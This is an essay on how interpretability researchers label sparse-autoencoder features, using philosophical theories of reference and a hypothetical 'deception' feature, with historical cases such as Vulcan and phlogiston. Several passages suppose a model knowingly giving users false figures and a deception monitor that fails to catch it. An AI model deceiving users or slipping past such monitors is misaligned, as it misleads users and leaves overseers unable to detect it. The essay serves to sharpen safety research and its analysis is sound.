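# When interpretability researchers name a feature, what secures reference to the real mechanism

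## What is a feature, and what does its label claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers design how a network learns, but learning produces the mechanism, and nobody writes down what its parts do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. They isolate parts of a network, observe when each one is active, and give it a short name in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns", "legal clauses" or "deception".

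"Reference" is philosophers' term for the relation between a word and the thing it is about. The word "deception" refers to something in human affairs. When a researcher uses it to label part of a neural network, it is harder to tell whether it also refers to something in that network. The question matters in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes among its safety uses monitors that raise an alert when unexpected features become active. How useful such a monitor is depends on how well the features' names match the mechanisms.

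### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. A neuron is one hidden unit of the network, and its activity on an input is a single number. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as firing when that number is above zero.

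Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, especially in networks that process images, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

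The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An activation of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. If most concepts are absent from most texts, a network can give each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction, with a little interference on the rare occasions when two occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five inputs into two dimensions. When the inputs were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.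 When a network has more directions than neurons, each neuron takes part in several directions and so responds to several unrelated things.

A neuron can also come to have more than one meaning without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on for A alone, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and must guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing here is in superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

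On either explanation, a single neuron is a poor thing to name, so researchers turned to directions instead. They call these features, though the word has never had one settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property humans can understand, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and leaned towards the last without committing themselves. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit, which is a subnetwork that carries out some task. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out a deeper ambiguity in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, which is that researchers use the word sometimes for an internal component and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden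 Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content.

The internal sense of "feature" is the useful one for studying labels. In this sense, a feature is a unit of analysis, usually a direction in activation space, that researchers treat as standing for something or performing a function, whether or not they are right. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure whose activity is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. Under that definition, calling something a deception feature already asserts most of what a researcher would need to prove.

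### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The directions do not come marked. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, it works in two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

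Here x is an activation taken from the language model. The encoder, a grid of learned weights E with learned offsets b and c, turns x into a longer list f, which has one entry for each feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive activity. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus the offset b.

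Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity, averaged over a very large number of activations, as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, so it penalises bad reconstruction. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of all the feature activities, so it penalises using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the relative weight of the two penalties. The columns of D are also fixed at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the ‖f‖₁ penalty by shrinking all the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate, without using fewer features.

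Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, and their largest dictionary had 131,072. The penalty is known to reduce the activity of features that are clearly present. Newer designs avoid this. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest entries of f and set the rest to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the original version mainly as a baseline.

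The SAE learns to compress the language model's activations, and its objective doesn't depend on what the model does with them next. It would therefore learn a pattern equally well if later layers ignored it. Bricken and colleagues noted that the features could in theory reflect structure in the training text "without any relevance to the network's function". Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are real units of the network. The objective also contains no words, so a finished SAE is a numbered list of directions without labels.

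### How a feature gets its label

Labeling thousands or millions of numbered directions is too much work for people, so researchers have another language model do it, which they call automated interpretation. Feldhus and Kopf trace this to a method that Bills and colleagues published in 2023, in which GPT-4 described every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They first run the model over 10 million tokens of varied text and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature, they then pick 40 passages of 32 tokens and mark the tokens on which the feature is active, noting the strength. They show these passages to a second language model and ask it what the passages have in common. Its answer becomes the label. One feature was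 active on passages with "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Paulo and colleagues put the cost at about $200 for a million features.

The choice of passages affects the label. The simplest procedure uses only those on which the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that this tends to produce specific labels that fit the strongest examples but miss much of the rest. Sampling evenly across all levels of activity can instead make the labels too broad to be informative. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when a researcher inspects only the top examples, and that their other meanings appear at lower levels of activity. They therefore gave their labelling model, Claude 2, a mixture of 49 examples, including ten from the top of the range and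 five chosen entirely at random.

A feature's label begins as a guess from a sample, which researchers can then score by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, calls a feature description a hypothesis and treats a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

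### Pointing, input claim and role claim

A researcher who writes "deception" beside a feature does several things at once, and they can succeed or fail separately.

One use of a feature's label is to point at a component, but the index number already does that. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, A/1/2357 means entry 2357 in dictionary 1 for model A. It refers to the same direction whether the label is "base64" (a way of writing data as letters and digits), "deception" or blank.

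The researcher also makes an input claim, about what makes the feature active. For a feature labeled "deception", the claim might be that it is active when a text depicts someone misleading someone else. Usually, though often without saying so, the researcher also makes a role claim, about what the feature does in the network's computation, such as helping to produce misleading answers. Anyone who proposes to catch a lying model by watching the feature, or to make it stop lying by turning the feature down, relies on a role claim.

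A label's input claim can be true while its role claim is false. This happens if a feature is active on exactly those passages in which one person deceives another, but later layers make no use of it. The reverse happens if raising a different feature makes the model's answers misleading, although in ordinary text that feature is active on advertisements and diplomatic letters, including honest ones. If someone copies the index from a different dictionary, it points to an unrelated direction, even though both claims may be true of some other direction in the network.

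Real features can also respond to one thing in the input and promote another in the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war in the output. The feature has to do with trade wars and bidding wars, so a label based only on its input would leave out war. Across several models, they found that labels written from activating texts were generally worse at capturing a feature's effect on the output than labels written from the tokens the feature promotes. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that is easy to describe by its output, which is words to do with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of its input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features separately on input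 and output, and found that those with high input scores were relatively ineffective for changing what a model writes, even when they looked relevant.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a general reason for the gap in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They prove that observing how a feature's activity varies with the output across natural texts does not, in general, determine what will happen when someone changes the feature. Natural texts move the activation only in certain ways, so two networks could respond identically to all of those movements and still respond differently to an artificial push in some other direction. In an example selected after the main analysis, they used the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical ranking put first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd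 raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The proof applies only to observational evidence, and a researcher with access to the network's weights can compute or test the effect directly.

Sometimes the evidence supports both claims. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, which is good support for the input claim. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which supports the role claim. They say they chose this case because it was easy. A computer can recognise Arabic script from its character codes, but it can't recognise deception that way.

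### An invented feature labelled "deception"

Suppose an SAE for a chat model has a feature numbered 4,117. A researcher collects the twenty texts on which this feature is most active. All of them are stories about swindlers, such as a man who sells a bridge he does not own, a false heir who charms a widow, and a card sharp who loses three hands on purpose before he wins the fourth. A labelling model takes these texts and labels the feature "deception".

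The label fits all twenty texts. So does "crime fiction", since each text is a story about a crime, and so does "talk about lying", if the narrators keep remarking on who has lied to whom. The texts are also compatible with a feature that represents the model's own intent to mislead, even though the model is only processing stories. To predict a swindler's next line, a model has to work out what a person would say to create a false belief, and it might do so with the same machinery it would use to mislead a user.

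These descriptions imply different activity on texts outside the twenty. If 4,117 tracks crime fiction, it should be active on a murder story in which everyone tells the truth. If it tracks talk about lying, it should be active on a philosophy lecture about whether lies are ever justified. If it tracks the model's intent to mislead, it should be active when the model knowingly gives a user a false figure in a spreadsheet, even if the conversation has no villain and never mentions lying.

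## What makes a scientific term refer to something unseen?

In 1897 the physicist J. J. Thomson wrote about "corpuscles" in cathode rays, the beams that cross an evacuated glass tube when a current passes through it. Nobody had seen a corpuscle, but Thomson inferred from measurements of the beam that corpuscles carried its charge. Sabrina Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that this was enough for the word to refer to electrons. A researcher is in much the same position when she writes "deception" beside feature 4,117, the invented feature whose twenty top texts are all stories about swindlers. She infers the mechanism from texts and numbers.

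Philosophers disagree about what makes such a word refer, and their theories give different verdicts on the label. The differences are clearest when the feature doesn't do what its label suggests. Suppose that feature 4,117 turns out to respond to crime fiction, including stories in which everyone tells the truth, and that it is inactive when the model knowingly gives a user a false figure. Suppose also that either no component of the network has the function of making the model mislead people, or another feature, 9,020, has that function but has no label.

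A related debate is about whether the words that language models write refer to anything. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that they can, because a model can inherit their reference from its training data. Even if Koch is right, and "deception" refers to human deception when a model writes it as a label, that does not connect the word to feature 4,117.

### Pointing at a direction by its coordinates

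The simplest way to name something is to point at it. Saul Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, calls the occasion a baptism. In one of his examples, a man points at a star and resolves that "Alpha Centauri" will mean the star with such and such coordinates. A researcher can do the same to a direction in activation space, and more exactly than any astronomer, because column 4,117 of the decoder is a list of numbers. It is tempting to argue from there to the label:

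1. The list of numbers picks out exactly one direction, at one layer of one model.
2. The researcher stipulates that "the deception feature" names that direction.
3. So the phrase refers to the direction, however badly she has misread the texts.
4. So "deception" names a mechanism in the network.

The argument is sound except for its last line. If a researcher picks as many random numbers as the layer has dimensions, scales the list to length one, and stipulates that "the deception feature" names the result, the name refers just as surely, but nobody has learned anything about the network. An astronomer who picks coordinates at random will usually find no star there, whereas any list of numbers that aren't all zero gives a direction. Geometry guarantees the reference, so it would hold even in a network that had learned nothing.

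Even pointing to a feature by number is less exact than it looks, because "Feature 4,117" covers both a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder. These are separate lists of numbers, and training doesn't force them to line up. The input claim is about what the encoder row responds to, but researchers who test the role claim by steering usually add the decoder column. Checking one therefore doesn't check the other.

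An index number can pick something out without describing it. David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the example "the physical property detected by means of the instrument with catalog number 12345". This phrase might name the property of fluorescing in ultraviolet light, but if the instruments had been numbered differently, it would have named another property or none. Someone can use the phrase correctly without knowing which property it names.

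"Deception" is different because the word already had a meaning before the researcher used it. If she had called the direction "glim", pointing alone would have fixed what the name referred to, and nobody would expect turning it down to make the model honest, as people do when the direction is called "deception". In Williams and colleagues' terms, pointing identifies a vehicle, and the borrowed word attributes a content to it. The theories of reference differ in what they add to the pointing.

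### Lewis: naming a thing by its role

Lewis wrote about terms that scientists introduce together with a theory. In one of his examples, a biologist posits hormones, substances of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. Each hormone's name refers to whatever plays the part the theory assigns to that hormone. Lewis's account is an exact version of a descriptive theory of reference.

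We can write a theory as one long sentence, T[d], where d is the new term and people already understand all the other words. For a deception feature, the sentence might be "d is active when the model is about to tell a user something it represents as false, and inactive when the model merely reports someone else's lie; raising d makes the model's answers more misleading, and removing d makes them less so." Replacing d with a variable x gives T[x], a condition that a given component either meets or fails to meet. The sentence ∃x T[x], which philosophers call the Ramsey sentence after Frank Ramsey, means that something meets this condition.

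The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed to interpret the new term through a conditional, ∃x T[x] → T[d]. If anything meets the condition, d does. Lewis objected that this leaves the reference of d open when nothing meets the condition, and also when several things do. His own definition is:

d = the y such that, for every x, T[x] if and only if x = y

In words, d is the only thing that meets the condition. If nothing meets it, d refers to nothing. The same is true if more than one thing meets it, since any choice between them would be arbitrary. Lewis defended this strictness by arguing that scientists who propose a theory can reasonably hope it has only one realisation. A theory with several new terms works the same way, with a list of things in place of the single x.

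What "the deception feature" refers to, if anything, depends on the rest of the network. If no component makes the model mislead people in the way described, the phrase refers to nothing, even though direction 4,117 exists and the researcher can point at it. If direction 9,020 meets the condition, the phrase has referred to 9,020 all along, and the researcher has applied it to the wrong direction.

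Lewis knew that few theories are exactly true, so he allowed that a term might name whatever comes nearest to meeting the condition, if it comes near enough. He also suggested treating a slightly weaker theory as the one that introduces the term. In his later paper *Putnam's Paradox*, he repeated that the description need not fit perfectly and added that it may include causal relations between the thing and the speaker. Frederick Kroon defended a view of this kind in the 1980s under the name "causal descriptivism".

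This flexibility is a bigger problem for labels than for physics. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, observes that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms. Physicists at least have a written theory, whereas readers of a one-word label have to supply their own. One reader may take "deception" to require only that the feature be active on stories about deceivers, while another may take it to require that the feature control the model's honesty. Lewis points out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. Dozens of features might satisfy the input claim alone, but perhaps none would also satisfy a demanding role claim.

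Another of Lewis's examples is close to interpretability. Suppose a theory explains a machine by its states, with laws such as "in state 1, a certain input sends the machine into state 2 and produces a certain output." Later, engineers give a complete account of the machine's internal parts. If their account implies that certain physical states obey these laws and that no others do, it follows without any further guess that these are the states the theory was about. With a neural network, the engineers have every weight from the start, but they lack a demonstration that one component obeys the laws and that no other does. The pipeline that produced the label for 4,117 processed one feature at a time, so it did not compare features in this way.

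### Kripke and Putnam: naming a thing by a sample

Kripke argued that descriptions often pick out the wrong thing. Many people know the logician Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt really did the work. If "Gödel" meant "whoever proved the theorem", everyone who uses the name would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would clearly be talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

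On Kripke's account, a history of use connects them to Gödel. Someone gave him a name, other people picked it up, and each speaker intended to use it for the same person as the speaker before. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, they lack that intention, and the chain to the emperor breaks. Later speakers in an unbroken chain can refer to the person even if they know almost nothing about him.

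Kripke extended this causal theory of reference to kinds of thing. He imagines people fixing the reference of "gold" as the substance instantiated by "the items over there, or at any rate ...". The word then covers everything of that kind, including gold that nobody has found. The sample can include a few pieces of fool's gold, because people can later reject them. People named some phenomena that nobody observes directly, such as electricity, by identifying them as the causes of certain experimental effects.

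A researcher could name a mechanism in the same way, by stipulating that "deception" refers to whatever mechanism in the network is at work when feature 4,117 is active on all or almost all of these twenty stories. If that mechanism detects crime fiction, then "deception" refers to a crime-fiction detector. Her measurements may all be correct, and she may be able to predict the mechanism's activity on new swindler stories, but her results would be about crime fiction rather than deception.

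Kripke discusses a case that closely fits these facts. People find some items and mistakenly observe in them a feature that a familiar kind, L, lacks, so they believe the items belong to a new kind, K. The items turn out to be ordinary members of L. Kripke holds that we would then say K does not exist. But if nobody had identified L before, we might well say that K exists and that we had been wrong about its characteristics. Suppose the first item is activity on swindler stories, and L is the detection of crime fiction. Then whether "the deception mechanism" refers to nothing, or to something we have misdescribed, may depend on whether somebody had already labelled a crime-fiction detector in the same network. It would be odd for a safety engineer's conclusion to depend on this, and both verdicts call for the same practical response.

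Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, notes that someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes that the liquid is the same as most of what people call water. If the glass holds gin, the speaker would not want anyone to accept the definition. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take an indefinite amount of research. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart, but Putnam holds that "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to the other liquid on Twin Earth, because that is what the speakers' samples contained.

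A researcher can therefore refer to a mechanism before she understands it. But her sample has to have one mechanism behind it, and Putnam gives cases where that assumption fails. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ chemically but have the same texture. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have a common cause, while in others the typical cases share only their symptoms. Where there is no common hidden structure, the surface characteristics decide what belongs to the kind. By analogy, "deception" might cover two mechanisms that both happen to drive feature 4,117, or the texts might share only a family resemblance.

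Putnam also held that most speakers rely on experts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. Safety staff who read "deception" on a dashboard rely on others in the same way. For feature 4,117, however, there is no expert. The labelling model saw only the twenty stories, and nobody has a test that separates a deception mechanism from a crime-fiction detector.

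### The qua problem

A sample always belongs to more than one kind. A gold ring is gold, metal and jewellery, so someone who points at it and says "this sort of thing" has not settled which sort they mean. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker could be naming the ring as gold, as metal or as jewellery. It is a serious objection to the causal theory, which was supposed to explain reference without relying on descriptions.

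The problem arises twice with a feature. The twenty texts already fit more than one label, and many components are at work inside the network on every text, including ones that respond to narrative prose, dialogue, names and money. "Whatever is at work here" therefore picks out all of these components or none in particular. Adding that the two things compared must be the same mechanism does not help, since Putnam himself held that which properties count as important depends on people's interests. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this forces him to replace a single notion of "same substance" with several, each relative to a theory. For example, someone who sorts documents may count two features as the same if they respond to the same texts, while someone who wants to stop a model from lying cares whether they have the same effect on its answers.

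A purely causal account also makes reference too easy for unseen things. Hao traces this objection through Berent Enç, Robert Nola and Stathis Psillos. If a term refers to whatever causes certain effects, it can hardly fail to refer, and "phlogiston", the substance people once thought burning things released, would name oxygen. Likewise, something in the network always makes 4,117 active, so if "the deception mechanism" means only whatever does that, no discovery could show that the label refers to nothing.

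More samples can narrow the choice, as when a murder story in which nobody deceives anyone separates crime fiction from deception. But W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that some alternatives survive any number of samples. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing at more rabbits can't distinguish them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but he would first have to translate "same", and Quine held that he could always adjust that translation to preserve whichever meaning he prefers.

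The same doubt applies to a feature. Feature 4,117 might stand for deception or for a momentary stage of a deception. Quine's argument matters less to a safety engineer than the ordinary qua problem, because monitors built on two interpretations that agree on every possible text and intervention will raise exactly the same alarms. "Deception" and "crime fiction" agree on twenty texts but differ on others, and a monitor built on the wrong one raises no alarm when the model lies. What makes a component represent one thing rather than another is a further question, on which philosophers of mind have their own theories.

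### Mixed accounts

The usual remedy for the qua problem is to put some description back into the causal theory, as Stanford and Kitcher (2000) do in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*. According to Hao, they hold that whoever introduces a term must associate it with a description that settles which of the sample's many kinds the term refers to. The description can mention nonessential properties of the kind instead of giving its essence.

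Psillos applied a mixed account to unobservable things. In the version that Hao discusses, a term refers to x if and only if

x causes phenomena φ, and D(x)

where D describes how x is supposed to cause them. An example adapted from Enç shows why the second condition matters. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it Snowwhite. The next morning he finds a broken teacup. Unless he has inferred something about the culprit, from tooth marks or footprints, he has no basis for saying that Snowwhite broke the cup, or that Snowwhite did not. Enç concludes that Smith has not yet managed to name anything he can go on talking about. A researcher who can say of a mechanism only that it is at work on twenty stories is like Smith before he looks for footprints.

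She does better if she names "the component that makes 4,117 active on these stories by registering that one person means to mislead another". If the activity comes from a crime-fiction detector, nothing causes it in the way she described, and the term is empty. It is empty even if 9,020 does make the model mislead people, because 9,020 is not what makes 4,117 active. On these facts, Lewis's method gives 9,020 as the referent, the purely causal theory gives the crime-fiction detector, and Psillos's condition gives nothing. Psillos's verdict seems the most useful to someone who is about to rely on the label, because it makes successful reference depend both on the component she examined and on her being right about how it works.

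Psillos recognised that the most serious question for his account is how much to put into the description D. If D includes too much, nothing will satisfy it, and if it includes too little, almost anything will. He trusted scientists to include the right amount. Hao is doubtful, because early physicists firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics contradicts. If that belief had been part of D, "electron" would have referred to nothing.

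Hao's solution builds on Nola, who described unseen things by their power to cause certain phenomena in certain circumstances. The description should include the experimental set-up, down to how to build the apparatus. A cloud chamber, which shows the tracks of charged particles as lines of droplets, measures too coarsely for quantum uncertainty to matter. Within its limits, electrons behave as if they had a definite position and momentum, so a description restricted to that set-up remains true after the theory changes. Hao adds that the restriction doesn't apply to the meaning of the word. Even if the first cloud chambers had all stood in the northern hemisphere, "electron" would still refer to electrons in the southern hemisphere.

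A label could follow this model. It would record that feature 4,117 is active on 32-token passages from a certain collection, at a certain layer, when one character misleads another. That may be true, and it would stay true whatever else researchers learn. But Hao also requires the description to single out one kind in those circumstances. Thomson's description met this requirement because it said that corpuscles were negatively charged, with a mass-to-charge ratio some 1,400 times smaller than a hydrogen atom's. A label based on twenty swindler stories doesn't meet it, because a crime-fiction detector would behave identically on all of them. Spelling out the conditions makes the researcher's statement less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make her sample more varied. She still needs to test the feature on the murder story in which nobody lies and on the spreadsheet with the false figure.

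Even a successful description fixes the reference only for the people who used it. Wolfgang Pauli introduced the word "neutron" in 1930 for an undetected particle that leaves the nucleus in beta decay, a form of radioactivity. James Chadwick used it in 1932 for the heavy, neutral particle he had discovered. In Hao's account, both men referred successfully, Pauli to what physicists now call neutrinos and Chadwick to neutrons. Similarly, two laboratories that each report a "deception feature" could both have sound evidence but be referring to different things.

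Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, argue that what a term refers to depends on what later scientists discover. As Hao summarises their proposal, a term refers to what a future theory's core description picks out, provided that earlier speakers shared some of its descriptions and that the future theory explains why those descriptions fit. Historians may well judge today's feature labels this way, but the proposal is of little use to someone who has to decide now whether to deploy a model.

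### How a label changes hands

In practice, the researcher's label goes into a database, and people who never saw the twenty texts use it. Gareth Evans showed in a 1973 paper, "The Causal Theory of Names", that a name can change its referent as it passes from speaker to speaker, without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland. On Evans's account, Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo's death. In either history, today's speakers refer to the island, even though the chain of speakers who passed the name to them leads back to the mainland.

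Evans concluded that Kripke had picked the wrong causal connection. According to a University of Washington handout on Evans, the connection that matters is between a thing and the information that speakers associate with its name. "Madagascar" names the island because the island is the dominant source of what people believe about Madagascar, whether or not those beliefs are true.

In another of his cases, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby, and the old people mistake him for Turnip. Younger people learn the name from them and use it for the stranger, and then the old people die. The name now refers to the stranger if the old people passed on little about the original Turnip, but it may still refer to the man who left if they passed on a great deal.

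Labels can move in the same way. Suppose a company trains a new SAE, and someone wrongly matches feature 4,117 in the old dictionary with feature 812 in the new one and copies the label across. Staff who join later learn everything they know about "the deception feature" from graphs of 812. By Evans's criterion they are talking about 812, even if the old reports were about 4,117. When they cite those reports as evidence, they attribute findings about one feature to another.

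Evans's criterion also raises a doubt about 4,117 before anyone copies anything. Its records show that it is active on certain stories. But people who read the label "deception" will also expect the feature to become active when the model lies and to be related to the model's intentions. Those expectations come from what they know about human liars, not from 4,117. If such beliefs make up most of what they associate with the label, 4,117 is not the dominant source of that information, and it is doubtful whether the label, as they use it, names 4,117.

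How much harm this does depends on how people are using the words. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Keith Donnellan (1966) distinguished two uses of a phrase such as "the man drinking a martini". In the referential use, the speaker has a particular man in mind. If someone at a party sees a man and asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?", the question is about that man, even if the man's glass holds water. In the attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. The chairman of a teetotallers' union may ask the same question because he has heard that someone is drinking a martini at the annual party. If nobody is, his question is about no one.

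"The deception feature" has both uses. A researcher who looks at a graph and says that the deception feature is active on this story is talking about feature 4,117, and her remark can be true even if the label is false. A safety plan that requires engineers to turn down the deception feature before release is meant to apply to whatever makes the model mislead people. If nothing fits that description, the requirement applies to nothing. Ordinary speakers may switch between readings in a similar way. Experiments in *Ambiguous Reference* support the view that natural kind terms sometimes take a causal reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversation.

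It is dangerous to pass from one use to the other. Hao continues the story of the chairman, who asks for the man with the martini. His informant brings him a man at random and falsely says that the man had been drinking one. The chairman looks at the man and announces that he will fine "the man drinking a martini". He succeeds in referring to the person in front of him, who has not drunk a martini. Safety staff can make the same mistake when they ask for the component that makes a model mislead people and receive feature 4,117 with its twenty stories about swindlers. They turn the feature down and confirm on the graph that it is off, but the model continues to give users false figures.

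## What happened to earlier scientific labels that misdescribed their objects?

When a researcher labels feature 4,117 "deception", the label may refer to nothing, to several things, or to a real mechanism that it misdescribes. She usually can't tell which at the time. Scientists in older fields have had more time to find out what their doubtful labels referred to, and the evidence that answered the question differed from case to case.

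### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of the future positions of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. Jupiter and Saturn followed the tables, but Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and Bouvard suggested that an eighth planet was pulling on it. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravitation was exact and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancies. He sent the position to Johann Gottfried Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune within one degree of it on the night he received the letter.

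Le Verrier later applied the same method to Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slowly around its orbit, and by 1859 he had shown that it moved about 38 arcseconds (38/3,600 of a degree) per century more than the pull of the known planets could explain. He concluded that another planet, or a group of asteroids, must lie near Mercury. That year Edmond Lescarbault, a doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had seen a small object cross the face of the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier visited Lescarbault in December, believed him, and announced the discovery on 2 January 1860. He named the planet Vulcan.

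Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades. Several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. Then in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity implies an extra shift on every orbit, even for a planet with no neighbours:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (half the long axis of its orbit) and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the result is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives a total of 43 arcseconds. This matched the figure astronomers had measured by then, so Vulcan was no longer needed to explain it.

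The two inferences seemed about equally good until somebody looked through a telescope. Le Verrier even had the details of Neptune badly wrong. He put it at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with an orbit of 217 years, when the true figures are about 30 and 165. Kripke uses this example in his lectures on naming. He says Le Verrier fixed the name as that of the planet that caused certain disturbances in the orbits of others. Since there was such a planet, Le Verrier referred to it despite his mistakes about its distance and orbit.

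"Vulcan" had a description of the same form, and the shift in Mercury's orbit did have a cause, the curvature of space and time near the Sun. But nobody holds that Le Verrier was referring to curvature. He meant a planet, and no planet does what he described. This favours mixed accounts of reference over a purely causal one. Mixed accounts, such as Psillos's, require a cause that works in roughly the way the speaker has in mind.

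Galle's sighting of Neptune was strong evidence because it didn't depend on the orbit of Uranus. Lescarbault's report seemed to give Vulcan the same independent support, but it rested on a single sighting by one observer, and Le Verrier, who received the report, already expected such a planet.

### Phlogiston and "dephlogisticated air"

Eighteenth-century chemists knew that ash weighs less than the wood it came from, that a candle under a glass soon goes out, and that a metal heated in air turns to a powder, called "calx", which turns back into metal when heated with charcoal. They explained all this with phlogiston, a substance that flammable things contain and give off as they burn. On this theory, the candle goes out because the trapped air can't absorb any more phlogiston, and charcoal restores the metal by giving phlogiston back to the calx.

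In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually strongly. He first took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775 he decided that it was "dephlogisticated air", which the lecture slides in NYU's *Kuhn* explain as air low in phlogiston and therefore able to support combustion. The gas was oxygen, though not pure.

Chemists still read many of Priestley's reports about "dephlogisticated air" as true, although nothing is dephlogisticated in his sense if phlogiston doesn't exist. On a strict descriptive theory, all his reports about the gas would be about nothing. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of historical papers, gives a modern equivalent for each of his gases: "alkaline air" is ammonia, "marine acid air" is hydrogen chloride, and "dephlogisticated nitrous air" is nitrous oxide. Such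 a glossary would be impossible if every name that contained a false theory failed to refer.

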